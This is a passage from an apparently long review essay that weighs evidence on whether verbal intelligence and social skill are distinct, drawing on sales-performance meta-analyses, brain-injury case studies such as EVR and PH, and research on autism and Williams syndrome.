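Many employers also have managers rate their salespeople. Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople*, analysed ratings and sales separately. They pooled 129 studies carried out since 1918, with 45,944 salespeople in all. Some of their average correlations differ greatly between the two measures:

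| Predictor | Supervisors' ratings | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | .40 | .04 |
| Potency (energy and influence over others, a part of extraversion) | .28 | .26 |
| Achievement (the drive to succeed, a part of conscientiousness) | .25 | .41 |
| Age | .26 | −.06 |

If mental ability, ratings and sales each follow a bell curve, a salesperson at the 90th percentile for mental ability has about a 71% chance of an above-median rating, but only a 52% chance of above-median sales.

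Mental ability had almost no relation to sales, and noise in the sales figures can't be the only reason. Differences in territory and luck create noise that could hide a real effect of mental ability, but the same noise would also weaken the correlation between sales and achievement, which was .41.

Managers may give a salesperson credit for things that don't show up in that person's own sales. *Drivers of Sales Performance* (Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal, 2010) cites research showing that factors other than actual sales, such as helping colleagues, explain most of the variation in managers' ratings. In *Predicting Sales Performance*, a summary of Vinchur and colleagues' work, Larsen raises the possibility that older and more intelligent salespeople spend time mentoring younger ones, which would raise the younger people's sales and lower the mentors' own.

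Intelligent salespeople may also be good at impressing their managers. Someone who can explain clearly why a sale fell through may get a better rating than someone who can't, even if both lost the customer. That is persuasion too, but an articulate person may find a manager easier to persuade than a customer, because the manager already knows the products and the jargon.

Evidence on verbal ability alone is scarce. At a large South African insurance company, scores on a verbal reasoning test did not significantly help predict managers' ratings of 170 brokers. A study of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of .15 about half the time, so verbal reasoning might still help predict ratings a little.

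The results for personality suggest that wanting to sell matters at least as much as intelligence. Being outgoing may help only up to a point. In 2013 the psychologist Adam Grant reported that call-centre salespeople with middling extraversion brought in more revenue than introverts or strong extraverts. One possible reason is that very outgoing people talk when they should listen.

### Adapting to the customer

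Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal carried out a larger meta-analysis of 268 studies from 1982 to 2008, covering 79,747 salespeople. They sorted the possible predictors of sales performance into 18 categories. One of these, adaptiveness, is very close to targeted persuasion. It means that salespeople change their approach during a conversation, or between customers, based on what they notice.

Adaptiveness had a corrected correlation of .27 with sales performance, and the correlation did not differ significantly between performance measured by sales figures and performance rated by managers. Knowledge of products and customers correlated with performance at .28, interpersonal skills at .24 and mental ability at .23. These figures are too similar to show that any one of the four matters most.

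The correlation for mental ability is also the least certain. It comes from 12 results and 1,928 people, whereas the one for interpersonal skills comes from 201 results. Three unpublished studies with null results would have made it non-significant. As in Vinchur and colleagues' analysis, mental ability seemed to predict sales figures less well than it predicted managers' ratings, but 12 results were too few to confirm the difference.

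Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal report that the correlation for interpersonal skills was not statistically significant, with an interval from −.12 to .65. With so many results, the average correlation should be accurate to within about .03, so the much wider interval seems to show how much the correlation varies between studies. Interpersonal skills may still matter a great deal in some sales jobs and very little in others.

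The category also mixes social skill with verbal skill. It covers understanding, persuading and getting along with people, and its examples include communication and presentation skills, so Miriam might score well for her presentations and Daniel for understanding customers. The mental ability category has the same problem, since it combines verbal tests with numerical and general ones.

Adaptiveness would be better evidence of a separate skill if it predicted sales among people of equal mental ability. Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal tried to test this with a model of five predictors: adaptiveness, mental ability, knowledge, engagement with the work and uncertainty about what the job requires. But the coefficients they report are identical to the simple correlations, as if the predictors were unrelated, even though adaptiveness and mental ability correlated at .41 in their data.

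Solving the model with the reported correlations lowers the coefficient for adaptiveness from .27 to about .12 and for mental ability from .23 to about .10. The five predictors together then explain about 17% of the variation in performance instead of 32%. Adaptiveness and mental ability each still seem to add to the prediction, but much less than in the published results.

Even this is uncertain, because the .41 comes from only 301 people. In a separate sample of 107 Dutch salespeople, adaptiveness correlated with mental ability at −.03. Those salespeople rated their own adaptiveness, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, because someone who has just had a good year may conclude that they adapt well to customers.

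### Intelligence with and without social competence

Those 107 salespeople took part in a study by Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues (2008), *When Intelligence is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance*. The researchers used two samples to test whether intelligence helps people sell only if they are also good with people. An average correlation near zero could hide such a pattern if intelligence helped some salespeople and hurt others.

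The first consisted of all 171 salespeople at a Dutch company that sold print advertising. They had 20 minutes to complete a 40-item reasoning test. For each item, they saw four similar figures and chose which two of six others belonged with them. They also rated their own social competence on ten statements, such as "I deal effectively with people". The company supplied each person's sales for the year, and the researchers subtracted the sales target.

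Reasoning was almost unrelated to self-rated social competence (.03), and people who reasoned better sold slightly less (−.16). Social competence by itself was unrelated to sales (−.01), but it affected how reasoning related to sales. Better reasoning went with higher sales among people high in social competence and with lower sales among people low in it.

The second sample came from 31 firms in fields such as banking, consultancy and IT, where salespeople sold more complicated products to other businesses. They took a shorter version of the reasoning test online. Some firms were reluctant to share their sales data, so managers were told to use actual figures to rate each person's sales against the company average. The analysis also controlled for self-esteem, optimism, conscientiousness and adaptiveness. Social competence again changed how reasoning was related to sales performance.

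The table below shows the expected performance of four kinds of salesperson, calculated from the published coefficients. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above or below average. Performance is in standard deviations, with everything else held at its average.

| Reasoning | Social competence | Advertising company | 31 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.19 | +0.40 |
| High | Low | −0.31 | −0.42 |
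| Low | High | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Low | Low | +0.29 | +0.08 |

In both samples, people who reasoned well but rated themselves low in social competence performed worst. Verbeke and colleagues say that people high in both performed best in both samples, but the coefficients for the advertising company imply that people low in both did about as well there, or slightly better. The link between poor sales and intelligence without social competence is therefore more consistent than the link between top sales and being high in both.

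Verbeke and colleagues suggest that intelligent but socially unskilled salespeople overwhelm customers with information. The customers may feel embarrassed that they can't follow and stop saying what they need. This is much like what happened with Miriam's memo. But the researchers observed no sales conversations, so they couldn't check whether customers reacted this way.

They also found that the link between reasoning and sales at the advertising company depended on two thinking styles. Better reasoning went with higher sales among people who liked comparing and rating different ways of doing things, but with lower sales among those who preferred to invent their own solutions. Only the first pattern recurred in the second sample. Testing several such combinations makes a chance result more likely, though the combination with social competence did appear twice.

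A bigger problem is that the salespeople rated their own social competence. The average rating was about 5.6, apparently on a 7-point scale, so someone one standard deviation below average still rated themselves about 4.9. Few of the people counted as "low" in social competence thought they were bad with people. In the second sample, the ratings correlated at .45 with self-esteem and .48 with optimism. The intelligent salespeople who sold least may have lacked confidence rather than social skill, or poor sales may have lowered their opinion of themselves.

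If the self-ratings do reflect social skill, the results suggest that being able to analyse a problem is not enough to sell a solution. But the reasoning test contained no words, so the study doesn't show how articulate the poor performers were, or whether good speakers have the same trouble.

### Emotional intelligence and political skill

Tests with right and wrong answers avoid the problem of self-ratings. In *Emotional Intelligence in Marketing Exchanges*, Kidwell, Hardesty and colleagues (2011) developed an emotional intelligence test for selling and carried out three field studies. Estate agents and insurance agents with higher scores brought in more revenue and kept more of their customers. The test still predicted their performance after the researchers controlled for mental ability, self-rated emotional intelligence and a general test of emotional intelligence.

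This is better evidence that a skill other than intelligence helps people sell. But mental ability tests are never perfectly reliable, so controlling for their scores can leave some of the effect of intelligence in the results, as in Osborne's example. The control for general emotional intelligence also suggests that part of what the new test measures is specific to selling. An experienced agent might know what to say to a nervous house buyer without being unusually perceptive about people in other situations.

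Emotional intelligence could also raise sales without making anyone more persuasive. McFarland, Rode and Shervani (2016), in *How Emotional Intelligence Shapes Sales Outcomes Through the Stressful Sales Role*, point out that salespeople face conflicting demands and have to decide how to handle them. Someone who can manage their disappointment may make ten more calls after a bad morning, when a colleague would give up. Kidwell, Hasford and colleagues (2021), in *Two Qualities that Top Salespeople Possess*, report that high emotional intelligence alone is not enough for success in sales, and that salespeople's confidence in this ability also matters.

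The benefit may be limited to certain kinds of work. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman found that people who scored higher on ability tests of emotional intelligence did better in jobs that require workers to control which feelings they show. In jobs without that requirement, they did slightly worse. Selling usually requires this control, since a salesperson has to stay friendly with a customer who is rude or can't decide. Results from sales may therefore not apply well to jobs such as accounting.

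The management researcher Gerald Ferris and colleagues study political skill, the ability to understand people at work and use that understanding to influence them. It resembles the manipulation that Machiavellianism questionnaires measure, but it doesn't imply cynicism or bad intentions. Researchers usually measure it with self-ratings, which is also a weakness of the social competence measure in the Dutch study. Gerhard Blickle and colleagues found that among car salespeople with high political skill, the more extraverted ones sold more cars. Extraversion may therefore help salespeople most when they also have political skill.

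In 2001 Ferris and two colleagues found a pattern like the Dutch one in jobs other than sales, with social skill more closely related to performance among workers with high mental ability. Verbeke and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Côté and Miners that suggests nearly the opposite, because high emotional intelligence seemed to compensate for low mental ability. If Côté and Miners are right, Daniel would benefit most from his skill with people, but in the Dutch results social competence did not help salespeople who reasoned poorly.

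The two findings differ on which people benefit from social skill. This may be because Côté and Miners used an ability test of emotional intelligence, whereas the Dutch salespeople rated themselves. The jobs also differed. Both findings suggest that mental ability and social skill are different. If they were the same ability, social skill could not make up for low mental ability, and high mental ability could not hold a person back.

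### Who gets hired

All these studies are also limited because they include only people who got the job. Hiring applicants with high test scores narrows the range of ability. This narrowing, called range restriction, lowers correlations, just as studying only students does.

Suppose mental ability correlates at .30 with sales among all applicants, and the company hires only the half with the highest scores. Scores among those hired are then about 60% as spread out as among all applicants, and the correlation falls to about .19. Researchers can reverse the calculation if they know how much hiring narrowed the spread, but they often have to guess that amount.

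Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated that general mental ability correlates at .51 with performance across all kinds of jobs. According to HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, psychologists had long treated mental ability as the best predictor of job performance.

In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that such estimates were too high. In many of the studies, employers had not used the test to choose the workers who took it, so hiring had probably done little to narrow the range of scores. Researchers had nevertheless corrected the results as if hiring had narrowed the range a great deal. Sackett and colleagues revised the estimate to .31. In data from this century, covering about 40,700 workers, the correlation was only .22.

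The revision shows that intelligence predicts performance in general less well than psychologists believed, so it is less surprising that intelligence predicts sales poorly. Range restriction can't explain the correlation of .04 between mental ability and actual sales. Even if the spread of mental ability among salespeople were only 60% of the spread among applicants, correcting for it would raise the correlation to only .07.

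Hiring has a more serious effect on the correlation between mental ability and social skill. Employers meet applicants in person and may hire someone who is strong in one despite being weak in the other. Suppose the two abilities correlate at .38 among applicants, as social intelligence and verbal knowledge do in Bryan and Mayer's meta-analysis. If the company adds the two scores together and hires the top half, the correlation among the people it hires will be about −.11. The company has rejected the applicants who are low in both, and many of those it hired are strong in one and only average in the other.

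Hiring could therefore have produced the near-zero correlation between reasoning and social competence among the Dutch salespeople, even if the two go together in the general population. It may also explain, more than any general relationship between the abilities, why a sales manager has met many brilliant but awkward salespeople and many charming ones who can't follow a contract.

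## Brain injuries that impair social judgement and spare measured intelligence

Hiring can make two abilities look unrelated because it determines who ends up in a sample. Studies of brain injuries avoid that problem because researchers can compare a patient with how his family and employers say he was before the injury. Neurologists have described patients whose injuries impaired their social skill but left their verbal ability intact, which shouldn't happen if social skill is just verbal ability applied to people. They have also described a few people who lost much of their language but could still work out what others believed.

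### Patient EVR

The best-known patient is an accountant whom researchers call EVR. Before he became ill, he was happily married with two children and was a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and the operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). This region is low in the front of the brain, near the midline, and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets.

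*Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that EVR then went through two divorces in two years, a series of failed jobs and a risky venture with a partner of doubtful reputation, which ended in bankruptcy. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who published the case in 1985, found that the patient had superior measured intelligence and above-average memory, and did well on many other tests. He seemed so capable that people suspected him of faking his problems, but his behaviour stayed the same for eight years. Eslinger and Damasio did not find these problems in patients with injuries higher up or further out in the frontal lobes, so frontal lobe damage in general doesn't explain them.

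EVR's case is better evidence than the more famous case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. According to accounts of his case, Gage was responsible and popular before the accident, and afterwards he kept his intelligence but stopped caring about other people's feelings. But standard intelligence tests did not exist then, and later writers may have exaggerated how badly his life turned out.

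The tests that neurologists use include vocabulary and verbal reasoning, so EVR's case shows that a person can keep a high verbal ability and still do very badly in life. It is less clear that he lost social skill. Taking two hours to pick a restaurant would strain a marriage however well he understood his wife, and a bad investment can come from poor judgement about money as easily as from poor judgement about a business partner.

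### Knowing what to do and doing it

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people behave. They described social situations to him and asked him to think of possible responses, predict their consequences and find ways of reaching a social goal. He did at least as well as healthy people. Greene and Haidt (2002) describe similar patients, who keep their abstract social knowledge but make disastrous decisions in their own social lives.

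If a psychologist asked EVR what to do about a colleague who objects to a new accounting system, he might well suggest finding out what worries her. In the office, nobody would point out the problem to him. He would have to notice Ruth's silences, think of asking her about them, choose that over his other options, and stop arguing about costs in the meantime. He would also have something to lose by choosing badly, which he doesn't when he answers a test question.

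*Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* lists several explanations for why patients like EVR fail in practice, including Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, when healthy people consider an option, they feel a trace of the bodily reaction that followed similar choices in the past, such as a sinking stomach at the thought of a shady business partner. Without that reaction, patients can list the advantages of ten restaurants, but no restaurant stands out to them. In support, Greene and Haidt cite findings that these patients have abnormal skin responses (a sign of bodily arousal) and do poorly on a gambling task that imitates real decisions.

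Another explanation is that the patients can't change their behaviour when it stops working. In reversal learning tasks, one choice earns rewards until the experimenter switches the rewards to the other. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* reports that people with orbitofrontal damage do badly on these tasks even though they understand the rules, and that the worst performers tend to be the most disinhibited. Someone with this problem might keep repeating a joke after his colleagues have stopped laughing.

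The other two explanations are more specifically social. Patients may have trouble working out what other people think, or they may have social knowledge that they can't retrieve when they need it. EVR's answers to Saver and Damasio suggest that he still had this knowledge, but he might fail to retrieve it during a conversation.

If either of the first two explanations is right, EVR's injury affected decisions of all kinds, and his social life suffered because it involves many decisions. His case would then show that a brain injury can impair judgement while sparing verbal ability and most social understanding.

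EVR had also learned how people behave long before his operation. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal injuries dated from early childhood. Their basic mental abilities were normal, but unlike EVR, they reasoned poorly about social and moral questions even when someone described the situation to them. The evidence from two people is limited, but it suggests that a person may need this part of the brain to acquire social knowledge, and that normal intelligence doesn't make up for the damage.

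*Social cognitive function in stroke survivors* describes a different difficulty. The people studied could choose an appropriate response to a social problem from a list but had trouble coming up with good ones themselves. They also missed signs that a situation was awkward. If their families noticed these difficulties in conversation, they saw much more wrong than a multiple-choice test would have shown.

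### What an intelligence test leaves out

An intelligence test takes place in a quiet room, where the examiner sets one problem at a time and tells the person when to start. In daily life, people have to decide for themselves what to do next, and a brain injury can damage that ability without lowering their IQ score.

In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess gave three patients with frontal lobe injuries several simple jobs to do within 15 or 30 minutes. All three patients had average or better scores for language and intelligence, but they had severe difficulty with the jobs, typically because they spent too long on one and neglected the rest.

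Scores on standard IQ tests also depend a good deal on knowledge acquired before the injury. John Duncan and colleagues reported in 1995 that three patients with frontal lobe damage and high IQs scored at least 20 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. "Preserved intelligence" may therefore mean preserved knowledge, and the loss of fluid intelligence, rather than damage to a separate social ability, might explain the patients' social failures.

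Later evidence suggests that lower fluid intelligence explains only some of the impairments that follow frontal lobe damage. María Roca and colleagues (2010) compared patients who had such damage with healthy people of equal fluid intelligence. The patients did no worse on some tests of planning and control, but they did worse on the Faux Pas Task, which tests whether people notice a social blunder.

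These objections matter less if verbal ability is defined narrowly, as vocabulary and comprehension. Suppose a patient keeps both but loses his fluid reasoning and can no longer keep his friends. His case still shows that verbal ability in this sense isn't enough for social skill, though it doesn't show that social skill is separate from reasoning.

### Evidence from groups of patients

A single patient could be unusual in unknown ways, so researchers have also compared groups. In 2003 Reuven Bar-On and colleagues gave an emotional intelligence questionnaire to 12 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or to two regions connected with it, the amygdala and the insula. The comparison group was 12 people with injuries elsewhere in the brain. The first group scored lower on emotional intelligence and had poorer judgement and more trouble in their social lives, although their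 IQs were normal.

Groups of 12 are too small to show equal intelligence. If one group's average IQ were really ten points lower, a comparison of this size would miss the difference about two times in three. The injuries in the first group were also in different places, so the result isn't about ventromedial damage alone.

A more serious weakness is that the participants rated themselves. *The impact of stroke on emotional intelligence* found that, in 100 stroke patients without language loss, self-rated skill with people was related to the patients' own reports of apathy, disinhibition and poor planning, but not to their families' reports. Patients with poor judgement may misjudge their own social skill. If they overrated it, Bar-On and colleagues' comparison would have underestimated the damage, but low mood or a general sense of failure could instead have lowered their ratings.

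In *The neural bases of key competencies of emotional intelligence*, Krueger, Barbey and colleagues instead used an ability test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test. They gave it to 21 Vietnam veterans with ventromedial injuries, 17 with injuries to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and further to the side, and 29 with no brain injury. Veterans with ventromedial damage scored lower on understanding and managing emotions, while those with dorsolateral damage scored lower on perceiving emotions and using them in thinking.

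*Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) found almost the opposite for perception. Twenty patients with ventromedial damage were worse than 23 healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine with dorsolateral damage were not significantly worse. With nine patients, the comparison would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations about half the time, so the two results may not conflict. It remains uncertain which injuries impair reading a face and which impair deciding what to do next.

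### Dementia and right-hemisphere strokes

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. Its first signs are usually changes in conduct, such as rudeness, apathy or a loss of sympathy, while memory and speech may seem normal for some time. In 2002 Carol Gregory and colleagues gave patients with this dementia the Faux Pas Task, the Eyes Test and questions about false beliefs. The patients did badly on all of them, though they could answer control questions about the same material. Patients with Alzheimer's disease had trouble only with a task that also relied heavily on memory. General mental decline therefore doesn't fully explain the social deficit.

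The disease spreads, however, and different patients lose different abilities. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour* places knowledge of social concepts in the front of the temporal lobes, and control of behaviour largely in the orbitofrontal and neighbouring frontal cortex. Damage confined to the orbitofrontal cortex spares knowledge of social norms, as it did in EVR. When the disease begins in the temporal lobes, people gradually lose the meanings of words, and their knowledge of social concepts declines too.

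That second group is evidence that verbal and social ability are connected. Someone who no longer knows what "tactless" means may also be losing the idea of tactlessness. The two may be lost together because, according to the model, the brain stores social concepts in the same system as other meanings.

Strokes in the right half of the brain can impair social understanding while sparing much of language. In most people the left half handles most grammar and word choice, so patients with right-sided damage often speak fluently and score well on vocabulary. Some of them nevertheless miss sarcasm, miss what a speaker implies, or can't tell from a tone of voice whether someone is annoyed. If a colleague said "Well, that went brilliantly" after a disastrous meeting, such a patient might know every word and still think she was pleased.

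In a 1999 study by Francesca Happé, Hiram Brownell and Ellen Winner, people with right-hemisphere strokes had more trouble with stories that depended on what a character thought than with stories that required other inferences. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the difference, because both kinds of story required it. A small group with left-hemisphere strokes did not show the same difficulty. But many right-hemisphere strokes spare the ability to infer what others think, and some impair attention, which could make a person miss the clue that a remark was sarcastic.

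### Losing grammar and keeping theory of mind

Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still work out what others believe. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported on a man who had lost most of his grammar but passed tests of false belief. They and a colleague described a second such patient a year later. These cases suggest that theory of mind does not depend on putting thoughts into sentences.

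In a typical test of false belief, a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves them to a cupboard. The person taking the test has to say or show where she will look. Anyone who answers "in the drawer" has distinguished her belief from the facts. Second-order tests add a step, such as asking where one person thinks another will look.

*Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar* (Apperly and colleagues, 2006) reports a more detailed study of a third patient, PH. He had trouble with language, especially grammar, including sentences with one clause inside another, such as "She thinks that the keys are in the drawer". Some psychologists believe that children need this construction to understand false beliefs. PH still performed almost perfectly on first-order false belief tests and on a second-order test that didn't use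 words. He also succeeded on a test of the meanings of mental-state terms.

PH had lost grammar but kept at least some vocabulary for talking about minds, so his case doesn't show that a person can reason about other people without any such words. He also had normal language before his injury, which may have helped him develop theory of mind even if he no longer needed language to use it. Siegal and colleagues (2001) add in *Mind over grammar* that some deaf children acquire grammar and still have difficulty with theory of mind, so grammar alone doesn't produce it.

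Brain imaging of people without injuries supports the separation. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues locate each person's language network, a set of mainly left-sided frontal and temporal regions that respond to both spoken and written sentences. In a 2024 review, Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev argue that this network is distinct from the networks for other kinds of thought, including the theory of mind network, which is used to think about other minds. The theory of mind network lies mostly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the midline of the frontal lobes.

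*No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network* (Shain, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2023) tested in 151 people how separate language is from reasoning about other people's minds. The language network responded more to stories about false beliefs than to other stories, but differences in wording accounted for most of the difference in response. The network showed no such effect when people thought about characters' minds without having to read.

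The networks still work closely together. In an earlier study, Alexander Paunov, Idan Blank and Fedorenko found that activity in both networks tends to rise and fall at the same time, both at rest and when people listen to language. That would be useful in conversation, where a listener has to combine the meaning of a sentence with a guess about why the speaker said it.

Like a double dissociation, these findings don't show how closely the two abilities go together across people.

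### Which abilities come apart

EVR and PH look like the two halves of a double dissociation, but PH's pattern is not really the reverse of EVR's:

| Patients | Impaired | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| EVR | Everyday decisions, including dealings with people | Measured intelligence, verbal ability, answers to questions about social situations |
| Some people with right-hemisphere strokes | Sarcasm, unstated meanings, characters' thoughts in stories | Most vocabulary and grammar |
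| PH and two similar patients | Grammar and much other language | Answers to tests of false belief |

EVR's main problem was his conduct, while the reports on PH describe his answers to a test. To be the reverse of EVR, PH would have to manage his marriage, job and money well despite his aphasia. He may have done so, but passing a false-belief test doesn't show it, just as EVR's good answers didn't show that he could live sensibly.

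PH and the right-hemisphere patients are a better match. Together they make a reasonable double dissociation between grammar and theory of mind, though each half consists of few people and the tests aren't equally hard. Understanding sarcasm is harder than passing a first-order false-belief test, which most children can do by about age five. PH could therefore have lost a good deal of subtlety and still scored almost perfectly.

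Chater's warning about back-up strategies also applies here. PH might have solved the problems by picturing where each person had been standing, whereas a healthy adult would have used words. The imaging results make this less worrying, because they show a similar separation in people who don't need a back-up strategy.

No comparable double dissociation exists between overall verbal ability and overall social skill. Aphasia usually damages some parts of language more than others, and researchers have rarely compared how well people get on with others before and after it. Their families could often judge this, but would have to separate a loss of social skill from the frustration of not being able to speak.

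### Where emotional intelligence and verbal ability overlap

Studies that select patients for their striking symptoms are likely to exaggerate how separate abilities are, because a patient who has lost both language and social judgement is less interesting to write about. A fairer method is to test everyone with a brain injury and compare the kinds of damage with the abilities lost.

In *Distributed neural system for emotional intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Barbey, Colom and Grafman (2012) measured emotional and general intelligence in 152 Vietnam veterans. They used the same ability test as Krueger and colleagues for emotional intelligence and a standard IQ test for general intelligence. They then divided the brain into small cubes and, for each cube, compared the scores of men with and without damage there.

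General intelligence and personality both predicted emotional intelligence. Verbal comprehension and processing speed were the components of general intelligence that contributed strongly, according to Memory Key's summary of the study, *Correlation between emotional intelligence and IQ*. Damage to a shared network of frontal, temporal and parietal regions was associated with lower scores on both emotional and general intelligence, and some of the damage that lowered emotional intelligence was in the language network. Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2014), in *Lesion mapping of social problem solving*, studied 144 patients and found a similar overlap for solving everyday social problems.

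These results are the best evidence in this literature against a clean separation. They come from far more people than the reports on EVR or PH, and nobody chose the veterans for having an unusual pattern of abilities.

Part of the overlap may come from the wording of the emotional intelligence test. A veteran with damage to his language network might misread a question about why a character feels guilty and lose the point even if he understands guilt.

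The method can also make distinct abilities appear to overlap. A metal fragment often damages neighbouring regions together. Much of the damage that mattered was to white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions, and damage to one bundle can impair two distinct abilities that both depend on it.

In *Lesion Mapping the Four-Factor Structure of Emotional Intelligence*, Operskalski, Paul and colleagues (2015) report that damage to the right orbitofrontal cortex and the left parietal cortex was still associated with lower emotional intelligence scores after the earlier study adjusted for general intelligence and personality. The orbitofrontal result fits the case of EVR, who had damage in that region.

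Operskalski and colleagues studied the parts of emotional intelligence separately in 130 of the veterans. Damage to several regions on the left side of the brain lowered scores for both perceiving and managing emotions, but other damage affected only one of the two. Recognising emotions in faces correlated at −.05 with knowing how one emotion turns into another, and at .30 with choosing good ways to handle other people's feelings. The first two skills are so weakly related that an injury could easily impair one and spare the other.

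This roughly matches the correlations in healthy people. Emotional intelligence and verbal knowledge correlate at about .35 in Bryan and Mayer's meta-analysis, so one would expect some overlap in the brain, but also much that is not shared.

There is less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence* (Martín-Aguiar, Fernández-Berrocal and Megías-Robles, 2026) found only four eligible studies of emotional intelligence in people with brain injuries. One was Bar-On and colleagues' comparison of 12 people with 12 others. The other three used overlapping groups of men from the same register of American veterans. These men were injured between 1967 and 1970 and took the tests more than thirty years later, which gave them time to find ways to compensate for the abilities they had lost.

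### Persuasion after a brain injury

None of these studies measured how often a patient changed someone's mind. EVR's divorces and lost jobs are weak evidence about persuasion, since a man can persuade someone to hire him and then lose the job because he doesn't finish his work. PH's good scores show that he could work out what another person believes, which is one part of persuasion, but he would have had great difficulty putting an argument into words.

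*Requests That Overcome Listener Reluctance* (McDonald and Pearce, 1998) comes closest to a direct test. In this study, people whose head injuries had impaired their planning had to word requests that the listener had some reason to refuse. For example, someone asking to borrow a car from a neighbour who worries about scratches should address that worry. The people with injuries were worse than uninjured people at dealing with the listener's reason. Miriam's memo also failed to deal with Ruth's real objection, though Miriam had no injury and Ruth never stated the objection.

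The result suggests that writing a persuasive request takes more than intact language, but the missing ability could just as easily be planning as insight into the listener. The study measured the wording of requests, so it can't show how many listeners would have agreed.

Researchers could learn more by having patients like EVR take part in conversations like those Hackenburg and colleagues studied. A large loss would be much easier to detect than the small differences between healthy people. If a patient had lost all of the 4.7 points by which an ordinary person shifts attitudes, about 80 conversations, or nearly 19 hours of typing, would usually be enough to show it, on the same assumption about noise as before. PH could not take the same test, because typing requires the grammar he has lost. He would need a task in which he could rely heavily on gesture, expression and timing, such as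 getting a stranger to give up a seat.

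## Developmental conditions in which language and social skill diverge

EVR and PH had learned about other people before their injuries and could still draw on that knowledge afterward. People with a developmental condition have to learn about others using the abilities they are born with. Skill with words doesn't seem to be enough for this, since many autistic people with high verbal scores don't grow up to be good with people.

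Clinicians diagnose autism from difficulties with social communication, together with repetitive behaviour and restricted interests. About half of autistic people also have an intellectual disability, but others score well above average on verbal tests.

### Verbal IQ and everyday social life

Researchers often measure everyday social skill with the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, an interview in which a parent or carer describes what the person does in daily life. It covers communication, self-care, and socialisation, which includes dealing with other people and forming relationships. Like IQ scores, Vineland scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the two are easy to compare.

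*Investigating the factors underlying adaptive functioning in autism* (Tillmann, San José Cáceres et al., 2019) studied 417 autistic people aged 6 to 31. Their average verbal IQ was 96, but their average Vineland socialisation score was 70. In the general population, about 39% of people have a verbal IQ below 96, and about 2% have a socialisation score below 70. In 71% of the participants, the overall Vineland score was at least 15 points below IQ, and the average gap among these people was 35 points. If IQ and Vineland scores correlated at .38 in the general population, about 18% of people would have a Vineland score at least 15 points below their IQ.

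Earlier research on autistic people without an intellectual disability found the same thing. *Social and Communication Abilities and Disabilities in Higher Functioning Individuals* (2007) covers 187 boys and young men with verbal IQs above 70, whose Vineland scores were substantially lower than their verbal IQs. The 84 participants from Yale had an average age of 12 and an average IQ of about 100, but their interpersonal skills were typical of three-year-olds. Comparisons with younger children are crude, though, because a single interview item can shift an older child's result considerably.

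The gap also appears in adults. In *Emotion Perception Mediates the Predictive Relationship Between Verbal Ability and Functional Outcome*, 37 of 41 autistic adults had an IQ of at least 90, but the average socialisation score was 71 among the 30 whose carers gave interviews.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers find participants. Clinicians diagnose people because of their social difficulties, so participants are almost certain to have low social scores, but not low verbal scores. Suppose verbal ability and social skill correlate at .38, and a clinic selects people two standard deviations below average socially. Their average verbal IQ would be 100 − .38 × 30 = 89, which is 19 points above their social score of 70. If the correlation were .80, the gap would be only 6 points. A large gap is evidence against a very close link between the abilities, but it doesn't show that they are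 unrelated. Tillmann and colleagues' sample also included relatively few people with an intellectual disability, which raised its average IQ.

More intelligent people in that sample still tended to have better everyday functioning, with correlations between .38 and .53 for the different Vineland scores. But an autistic person with a high IQ could have a very low Vineland score.

The Vineland also records what a person typically does, and a parent may not know what that person could do in better circumstances. A boy who understands his classmates but avoids them because they bully him will get a low score. Tillmann and colleagues found that parents' ratings of social symptoms predicted Vineland scores, while clinicians' direct observations did not. Parents supplied both the symptom ratings and the Vineland scores, so their general view of the child may explain some of the agreement.

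### Friendliness in Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition in which about 28 genes are missing from one copy of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome often talk fluently and eagerly approach strangers, but have great difficulty with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern. According to *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques*, they are commonly described as having the opposite social profile to autistic people.

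They do tend to be the opposite in how readily they approach others, but their social judgement is often poor too. The same review cites a study in which people with Williams syndrome were more likely than others of their age to choose to approach untrustworthy-looking faces. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* describes poor awareness of the danger from strangers and difficulty keeping up a two-way conversation, often with a reliance on stock phrases. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* sums up the condition as high social motivation with weak social cognition. Someone can therefore want company a great deal without understanding people well.

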